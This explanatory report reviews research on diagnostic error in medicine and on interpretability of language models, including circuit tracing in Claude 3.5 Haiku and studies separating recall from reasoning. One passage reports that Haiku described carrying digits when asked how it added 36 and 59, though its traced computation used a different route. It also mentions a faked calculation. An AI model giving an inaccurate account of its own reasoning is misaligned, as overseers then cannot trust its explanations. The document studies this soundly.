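On the four cases that resembled a recently seen disease, the less knowledgeable residents wrongly diagnosed that disease 0.97 times on average, and the more knowledgeable ones 0.35 times (p = 0.001). When the residents hadn't recently seen the disease, the two groups made this mistake about equally often (0.61 and 0.52). Both groups spent about 79 seconds on each potentially misleading case, so the less knowledgeable residents hadn't rushed. They also reported as much clinical experience as the others.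 But the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so the groups may have differed in some other way.

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) varied doctors' knowledge by randomly assigning 91 residents at eight Brazilian hospitals to spend two hours studying cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents compared the possible diagnoses feature by feature, then checked their work against tables that experts had filled in. A week later they saw a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, followed by test cases from both groups of diseases. The table gives their average scores on the test cases, out of 1.

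| | No recent look-alike case | Recent look-alike case |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied this group of diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Had studied the other group | 0.36 | 0.24 |

After a look-alike case, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.16 higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.004). Everyone had practised the same way of comparing diagnoses, so the difference came from which diseases they had studied rather than from a general improvement in reasoning.

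The paper concludes that the training protected residents against bias. That is plausible, but the training may have just made them better at diagnosing those diseases. It also raised scores by 0.05 when there was no look-alike case, and the difference between that gain and the gain with a look-alike case could be due to chance. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that specific knowledge reduces errors in a situation designed to produce bias.

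### How deliberate reflection works

Deliberate reflection is meant to make doctors use the knowledge they already have. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The doctor reads the case and writes down an initial diagnosis, then returns to the case and lists the findings that support it, those that oppose it, and those that are absent but would be expected if it were right. The doctor does the same for at least one alternative, usually two, then ranks the diagnoses and picks the most likely.

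Suppose that the man with chest pain has high blood pressure and is sweating. The pain was at its worst from the first moment and spread to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other, and his heart tracing and first blood test are normal. His doctor might write:

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (initial diagnosis) | Chest pain, sweating, age, high blood pressure | Pain at its worst immediately; difference between the arms | Changes in the heart tracing or blood test |
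| Aortic tear | Sudden pain spreading to the back, difference between the arms, high blood pressure | None | None so far; a scan is needed |
| Clot in the lung | Sudden chest pain | Difference between the arms | Breathlessness, low oxygen |

The doctor would now rank an aortic tear first and order an urgent scan. But the table depends on what the doctor knows. A doctor who had never learned that an aortic tear can lower the blood pressure in one arm might leave that finding out, or list it without seeing what it meant. That doctor could follow every step and still diagnose a heart attack.

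In the last phase of the 2010 experiment, the residents used deliberate reflection to diagnose the four look-alike cases again. The second-years' score rose from 1.55 to 2.03, reversing most of the drop that the earlier cases had caused. The first-years, who hadn't been misled, also improved, from 2.03 to 2.31.

No comparison group reconsidered the cases without the procedure, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the residents in Monteiro's thesis gained only one percentage point when they could reread their cases and change their answers.

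### When reflection failed

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 fourth- and fifth-year students to three groups and gave them four written cases. The comparison group wrote down its first impression. The other two groups completed a reflection table, one with two alternative diagnoses and the other with six.

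Reflection didn't help. The first-impression group got 47% of its diagnoses right. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42% in the group asked for two alternatives, and from 45% to 41% in the group asked for six. None of the differences between the groups' final scores was statistically significant. The students rarely changed their diagnoses. They replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one 30 times and a right one with a wrong one 40 times.

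The students' tables included the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but the students chose it in only about 42%. They often knew of the right disease but couldn't tell that it fitted the case better than the others. They lacked the knowledge of discriminating features that helped the residents in Rotterdam and Brazil.

Another possible explanation, according to Lambe and colleagues, is that students analyse cases carefully even when asked for a first impression, so the reflection table adds little. They also note that the cases were difficult but not complex, whereas earlier studies had found that reflection helped mainly with complex cases.

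If missing knowledge is the problem, supplying some of it should help. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested this with 90 fourth-year students in Berlin in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Each student examined six simulated patients with shortness of breath and could order up to 30 tests. One group worked without help, a second had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and a third did the same with a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses. The checklist included the correct diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and the researchers warned students that the correct diagnosis might not be on it.

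| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Told to list and rank diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Checklist without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Asking students to consider more diagnoses made little difference, but giving them a list of 17 that included the correct one raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. When the list didn't include the correct diagnosis, students took longer and felt more confident than those without help, but were slightly less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra confidence is more worrying because it could make a doctor less likely to look further.

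AI advice can have a similar drawback. In small or non-randomised studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

### Why the results differ

Reflection improves accuracy only if it corrects more diagnoses than it makes wrong, so the same procedure can be useless, valuable or slightly harmful. In an invented example, a doctor who knows the relevant diseases well corrects 30% of wrong first impressions on reflection and abandons 3% of right ones. In 100 easy cases with 90 correct first impressions, reflection would correct three errors and introduce about three. In 100 hard cases with 40 correct first impressions, it would correct 18 errors and introduce about one. A student who corrected only 5% of wrong impressions and abandoned 10% of right ones would correct three errors in the same hard cases and introduce four.

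The research roughly fits this picture. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review, describes one study in which guided reflection helped only with complex cases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes another in which conscious analysis made residents more accurate on complex cases but made students less accurate. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may require adequate background knowledge, but they warn that the residents may have benefited simply from having more time.

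Whether reflection helps seems to depend on whether the doctor knows enough for the particular case, and seniority is only a rough guide to that. Some cases can be too hard even for knowledgeable doctors, and students can benefit from reflecting on cases within their reach. One study in the 2016 review found an effect in students.

### What the reviews conclude

In a 2016 review of 28 studies with 2,732 participants, Lambe and colleagues judged guided reflection the most consistently successful approach. All five reflection studies reported some benefit, but overlapping teams had carried out four of them. Two years later, Lambe and colleagues found no benefit in their own trial.

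Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled effect size of 0.38 for reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). This is a small to moderate benefit if the effect is in standard deviations, as is usual. They could not estimate the effects of other interventions because of problems with those studies' methods. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, found small improvements across 26 studies of tools meant for use at work rather than in teaching.

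Teaching doctors about biases has a weaker record. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a trial in which senior medical students learned strategies for catching their own biases but still made as many errors as untrained students. The 2016 review includes a more direct comparison, in which a checklist of possible diagnoses improved accuracy but a checklist of biases didn't. In another study from that review, doctors diagnosed more accurately when they reconsidered a case with a misleading detail removed, while a general warning about misleading details had no effect.

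Some trials of bias training have succeeded. Hartigan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had this training made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a teaching guide from January 2026, cites a study in which final-year students did better after learning about common biases. But both studies used cases built around particular biases, so they are better evidence that training helps people spot those biases than that it reduces errors in ordinary practice.

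Recent publications still disagree. The same guide attributes diagnostic errors largely to bias rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. Sánchez (October 2026) holds that the two contribute to a similar degree and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. Neither claim is based on a new count of errors, and Sánchez's, which has a single citation, comes from the background section of a review about AI. The systematic review *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* (December 2025) included 50 papers, but they varied widely in design and in how they measured success, from diagnostic tests to diagrams of students' concepts.

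The evidence supports teaching doctors to distinguish similar diseases more strongly than it supports teaching them the names of biases. Most of it comes from students and residents working on written cases, and it does not show precisely how many errors are caused by bias and how many by missing knowledge.

Reflecting deliberately on every patient would also take a lot of time. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong argued that doctors must reflect selectively. They added that the experiment did not show how a doctor could tell when a useful mental shortcut had become a harmful bias.

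## What do traced circuits show about the routes a model takes to an answer?

Researchers can trace at least part of the computation a language model uses to reach an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such traces for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In several of the paper's cases, the model computed an intermediate result and used it, usually alongside other routes to the same answer.

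### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram showing which features contributed to one output token and how strongly they influenced each other. Researchers can't easily draw one from a model's own neurons, because a single neuron typically takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLPs, the parts that work on one position at a time. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, but training penalises it for using many at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical token. This makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can name.

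Writing x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, and E and D for tables of learned numbers, the transcoder computes:

feature activations: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

imitated MLP output: ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line makes the network "cross-layer" because a feature in layer 3, for example, can contribute to the output of layer 3 and every later layer.

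The imitation has an average error of about 22% for Haiku, so the researchers add *error nodes*, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output for that one prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what produced them.

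The influence of a source feature s on a target t is then the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each source contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the weak ones. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature, names the feature, and groups related features by hand. The "Texas" group in the Dallas example includes a feature for law and government in Texas, although the question has nothing to do with law.

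The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

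### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, with some contribution from the word "state". Separately, the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features favour "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to features that promote the word "Austin", bypassing Texas.

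When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the most likely completions became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%), which are capitals of the wrong states. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the most likely completion was "Texas" (66%), the bridge entity. Suppressing different steps in the chain therefore produced different kinds of wrong answer. The kind of wrong answer might also indicate which step failed when errors occur naturally, but this experiment can't show that because its errors were artificial.

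The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features taken from similar questions about other places. The table shows results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with the strength of the new features given as a multiple of their normal activation.

| Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
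| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence of latent chaining, because the later computation produced the capital of whichever state was represented there. Places that aren't American states required a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit processing a question about a state.

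The swaps show that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much they contributed to it in an ordinary run. The researchers pushed these features to minus two times their normal value, well beyond switching them off. The swaps don't measure the shortcut from Dallas directly to "Austin" either. The Dallas features stayed active during the swap to California, so the shortcut was too weak to produce "Austin" against an opposing signal of that strength. It might still have contributed a good deal when nothing opposed it.

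In Anthropic's research paper, two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" the shortcut. The company's account for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), oversimplifies this by describing the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows two paths running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit exactly, with "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The graph shows neither recall of the whole sum nor the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

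Ameisen and colleagues checked that the paths were separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate one mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence, as expected if it had used 9 plus 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model output 91, although the same logic would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

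The step from final digits 6 and 9 to a final digit of 5 is itself a memorised fact, like an entry in a table of single-digit sums, but the model also uses it in other contexts. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also helps to complete a citation to the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the most likely year became 1998.

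When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before, with no carrying, so the model's account of its route was wrong in this case. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. The explanation came after the sum, so it isn't evidence about written reasoning that precedes an answer.

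### Choosing a question for a patient

The medical cases come closer to the diagnostic tasks that researchers set for doctors. In the main one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku has to name one other symptom to ask about, and its answer is "visual disturbances".

That is a sensible question if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, but features for preeclampsia were active. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure, and they activated features for other signs of the disorder, including vision problems and protein in the urine. Features for biliary disease, which affects the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active as an alternative diagnosis.

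When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, activity in four of the five groups of symptom features they tracked fell to zero. The model now proposed asking about "decreased appetite" and explained that the likely problem was an inflamed gallbladder or other biliary disease. The preeclampsia diagnosis therefore worked much like Texas in the Dallas question, as an unwritten intermediate result that determined the output. Without it, the model still gave a fluent justification, but for a different diagnosis.

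Another case is less clear. A 45-year-old man has had worsening fatigue and breathlessness for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. Haiku proposes asking about chest pain. The answer could help distinguish heart failure, which fits his symptoms, from *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that more typically causes severe chest pain. A doctor who had compared the two conditions might well ask the same question.

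In the graph, swollen ankles and breathlessness fed into the heart-failure features, as they should. The features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Both groups, along with features for heart and circulatory symptoms in general, then made "chest" a more likely output. Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis. It may simply have associated heart trouble with chest pain. Haiku wrote that chest pain would change the diagnostic approach, but it wrote this after choosing the question, and the addition case shows that such an explanation proves little.

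Suppressing the heart-failure features might have helped show whether the model was weighing two diagnoses or relying on a general association with heart trouble. If it was weighing two diagnoses, removing one should change which question is most useful, whereas a model relying on the general association might still produce "chest pain". The published account of this case includes only the graph and reports no such test.

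### Several routes at once

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated, even in simple recall. When Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one path runs from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another runs from the word "sport" to sports in general. The second path makes any sport more likely than an unrelated word, but it couldn't single out basketball on its own.

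A single computation can also push towards two different answers. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, features for "4 + 5" directly promote the answer "9", but they also supply the 9 that a later step multiplies by 3 to get 27. Other features, which detect that the sum is part of a longer expression, help to activate the multiplication. So the model has to compute the intermediate result without outputting it as the answer.

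If several routes contribute to the same answer, the answer could be partly recall and partly inference, and a single label may not correspond to anything in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas features provide 50% of the input to the features that promote "Austin", and that Dallas provides 60% of the input to the Texas features. Dallas's influence through Texas is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the direct connection from Dallas provides another 0.10, three-quarters of Dallas's influence runs through Texas, the bridge entity. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each feature's influence on an output in the same way, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths.

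Such a proportion would describe the traced computation better than either label does, but it wouldn't show what would happen if one route were missing, since either might be enough to produce "Austin" alone. Both routes favour the right answer in the Dallas question, so the example also can't show which would determine the output if they favoured different answers. For predicting errors, whether the routes favour the same answer may matter more than which contributes more.

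Whether a route counts as recall or inference also depends on how finely one describes it. The steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin are both recalled associations, so latent chaining in this example consists of two recalls, with the result of the first feeding into the second. The model also retrieves stored facts when it takes a shortcut, but it connects them differently.

### Limits of the graphs

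The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from these successes and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". Most of the answers they traced were correct, with a few exceptions such as an invented citation and a faked calculation. The study therefore shows that certain routes exist, but not how common they are or whether one produces errors more often than another.

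Circuit tracing works poorly on some of the prompts that matter most for studying errors. When a question mentions an obscure person or place, error nodes dominate the graph because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them. A question about a little-known Texan town would test inference better than one about Dallas, but its graph is more likely to be uninformative. Long chains of internal steps are also hard to trace because the method loses information at each step.

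Some of the apparent shortcuts could come from the tracing method, which takes attention patterns as given and so can't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter in the prompt but didn't show the important step, how the model had identified 1945 as correct, so a reader could mistake the process for copying.

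The transcoder can also shorten a path by allowing one feature to contribute to many layers. In one comparison on a smaller model, the average path had 2.3 connections with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The researchers warn that the simpler graph may misrepresent the model's causal structure. The direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" might therefore be a stored association or a longer process that the transcoder compressed. The interventions tested whole groups of features rather than this connection, so the evidence is stronger for the Texas step than for the shortcut.

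### Later work

Other groups can now trace circuits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for models whose weights are public. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns, which addresses one of its main gaps.

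Two 2026 papers apply the graphs to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces a small Google model that handles both images and text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* compares a model trained to write out its reasoning with the model it came from, and traces why the trained version writes "Wait" and changes course. The results support earlier findings that such training repurposes existing representations.

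Tracing circuits also takes a lot of work. Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours to understand the circuit for even a prompt of a few dozen words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the naming and grouping of features, but it was tested on only one model and 15 graphs, and its grouping ignores how influence flows between features. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead use a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate results of reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Like a probe, though, it can't show that the model used those results.

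These follow-ups mostly improve the tools or extend them to new tasks, rather than testing whether the circuits found in Haiku recur in the strongest current models. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to research with more immediate safety uses. One reason was that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Latent chaining may therefore matter more in current models than it did in Haiku.

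## Do recall and inference use separate parts of a model?

Some parts of a language model matter more for remembering facts than for solving problems, but the evidence so far doesn't show that recall and inference use separate parts. The main difficulty is that most studies compare questions that seem to need memory with questions that seem to need reasoning, and assume that the model uses recall for the first set and inference for the second. The circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku give reason to doubt this assumption, since several pathways often contributed to one answer.

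### Switching parts off

A *double dissociation* would be good evidence for separate parts. This is a pattern in which removing one part harms recall but not reasoning, and removing another harms reasoning but not recall. Half of this pattern is weaker evidence, because one task may be easier to disrupt than the other.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 28-layer model. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, then looked for layers, neurons and attention heads that behaved differently on the two sets. (An *attention head* is one of several units in a layer that move information between positions in the text.) Of the heads with a consistent pattern, 239 favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and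 125 were mixed. They then disabled the parts that favoured each kind of question.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate parts would produce this pattern, but the experiment is very small. If the figures are percentage points, each of the two large effects amounts to four or five questions out of 30.

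The location of the parts is also unclear. The text places recall mainly in layers 0 to 6 and reasoning in layers 17 to 27. But the table of layers whose preference held up under cross-validation (a check on different subsets of the data) lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and fifteen layers for recall, including 17, 19 and 25. Disabling fifteen of 28 layers would almost certainly ruin all the model's answers, so the researchers must have disabled something smaller, but they don't specify what. The abstract also describes a consistent pattern across three model families, but the stated setup covers only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves the other two families to future work.

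The recall and reasoning questions differ in more than the thinking they require. Some of the reasoning questions are puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where the model must work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. These puzzles are much longer than a recall question such as "What is the capital of France?" and are full of unfamiliar words. In another reasoning question, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The model could infer the answer, but it could also recall it or copy the only continent mentioned.

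### Removing narrowly used weights

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, sorted a model's weights, or learned numbers, by how widely the model uses them, rather than starting from two sets of questions (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

The method uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A direction has high *curvature* if a small change to the weights along it makes the loss rise steeply. A passage that the model has memorised word for word may depend heavily on one direction, but other memorised passages depend on other directions, so each of these directions has almost no curvature when averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that many different texts depend on keep a high average curvature.

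The researchers write each table of weights W as a sum of components:

W = Σ C(i,j) u(i) v(j)ᵀ

Here v(j) is a pattern in what enters the table, and u(i) is a pattern in how changes to the table's output would affect the loss. If μ(j) and λ(i) measure the strength of these patterns across ordinary text, the estimated curvature of a component is λ(i) × μ(j). The edit keeps components in order of curvature, highest first, until they reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. For example, if the values of λ are 3 and 1 and those of μ are 2 and 1, the four curvatures are 6, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 12. To keep at least 60% of the total, the edit would keep the components with curvatures 6 and 3 and delete the other two.

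Merullo and colleagues applied this edit, with a threshold of 60%, to the MLPs in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit, and 3.4% after it. The edit harmed other abilities to very different degrees.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
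| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One quiz, TriviaQA, appears in both forms of factual question, which allows a direct comparison. The edited model could still find an answer in a supplied page, but it was worse at retrieving answers from its own weights. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model for the chief executives of companies.

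The result for mathematics is more surprising, since most people would call it reasoning, yet the edit impaired it more than factual recall. One example suggests that the edit damaged the model's arithmetic but not its ability to plan the steps. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

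Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need narrowly used directions. These explanations may not be very different, since Haiku used memorised single-digit sums as a step in addition.

The logic scores don't guarantee sound reasoning either. In an example meant to show an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluates a Boolean expression as false, but groups the terms wrongly and gets an intermediate value wrong.

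The edit was also tuned to suppress memorised text, so it can't show whether some other edit would damage logic and spare facts. It therefore provides half of a double dissociation, though from a much larger set of tests than the Qwen experiment. The results form a gradient rather than two groups, with mathematics between factual recall and recitation.

### A direction for reasoning

The same layers might also do both recall and inference, with a signal in the residual stream determining which. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

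They collected reasoning questions and memory questions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, just before the model began to answer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (average of x over reasoning questions) − (average of x over memory questions)

The researchers can push the model along this direction by adding a multiple of it, or erase the direction by removing whatever part of x lies along it. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1, these operations are:

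push: x → x + αr

erase: x → x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose the averages have two numbers instead of several thousand, with (5, 2) for reasoning and (1, −1) for memory. Then r is (4, 3), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). A new question with x = (2, 1) has a reading of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 along the direction. Pushing with α = 0.1 gives (2.4, 1.3) and raises the reading to 2.7. Erasing the direction gives (0.24, −0.32), which has a reading of zero.

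The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the memory questions included factual questions from PopQA. Both groups also included questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each exam question from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needed, and the researchers split the questions between the groups at 0.5. These scores correlated strongly with readings along the direction in two models with reported figures (0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B). Programming tasks, which seem to need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

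Hong and colleagues then pushed the models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions. They used separate validation questions to choose how strongly to push. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
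| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Some of these gains are large, though several are only about a percentage point. The table compares each steered model with the unsteered one, not with a model pushed equally hard in a random direction. But a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the opposite effects the researchers found, with accuracy on the memory questions rising as they pushed further towards memory and accuracy on GSM8K rising as they pushed towards reasoning.

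Another test in the same study is less persuasive. The researchers picked 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and for which its reading along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's label. Shifting the reading to the side that matched the label raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Because every answer was wrong to begin with, accuracy could not fall, and almost any disturbance might have corrected some of them.

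The result most relevant to separate routes comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a mild push even helped slightly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were recalling some of the answers. The two sets are similar, so this comparison depends less on the type of question than on whether the model could have memorised it. But the researchers infer the memorisation partly from the effect of the push, so the test does not independently confirm which route the models took.

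Hong and colleagues count GSM8K, a set of math word problems, as reasoning, while in Merullo and colleagues' experiment mathematics was more fragile than factual recall. Both results make sense if solving a word problem takes a plan and some arithmetic, and only the arithmetic depends on narrowly used weights. They are harder to reconcile if all reasoning uses the same part of the model.

### Do the probes detect reasoning or the type of question?

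Activations will differ between a mathematics problem and a trivia question even if the model processes both in the same way, because it has to represent what kind of question it was given. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, based on a test of Qwen3-14B with 250 questions for each of three types of reasoning: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

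The researchers then predicted part of each activation from the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted that part. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three types. They conclude that the probe had been detecting the format rather than the reasoning.

The design practically guaranteed this result, so it is less decisive than it looks. Every deductive question came from one dataset, every inductive question from a second and every abductive question from a third, so grouping the questions by source gave the same three groups as grouping them by type of reasoning. If an activation averages 10 on the deductive questions, 4 on the inductive ones and 1 on the abductive ones, removing what the source predicts subtracts each group's own average and leaves all three averages at zero. That happens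 whether the original differences came from the layout of the questions or from a real difference in reasoning. The probe was a logistic regression, which can't learn to tell the groups apart once they all have the same average.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and length. Their experiment shows that a perfect probe score is poor evidence for separate kinds of reasoning when each kind comes from its own dataset, but it doesn't show that the kinds are the same inside the model. It compares three kinds of inference, so it doesn't test recall against inference.

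The researchers also tried steering the model from one type of reasoning towards another. This corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers they tested, compared with an average of 31.7% for steering in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The test included at most 15 questions, too few to rule out a real effect.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, applies the concern about format to the contrast that Hong and colleagues studied. When Nabi first compared mathematics problems with factual questions, prompt length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then built a set of 400 questions with similar lengths, which cut the AUROC for length to 0.66. On this set, a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, separated reasoning from recall perfectly, but a classifier given only which words each question contained also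 reached an AUROC of 0.991.

Hong and colleagues partly address this, because their direction also separates two halves of a single exam that uses one format. But a physics calculation and a history question still use different words, and GPT-4o may have relied on those differences when it scored them. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording almost fixed and vary whether the model could have memorised the answer, as GSM-Symbolic does.

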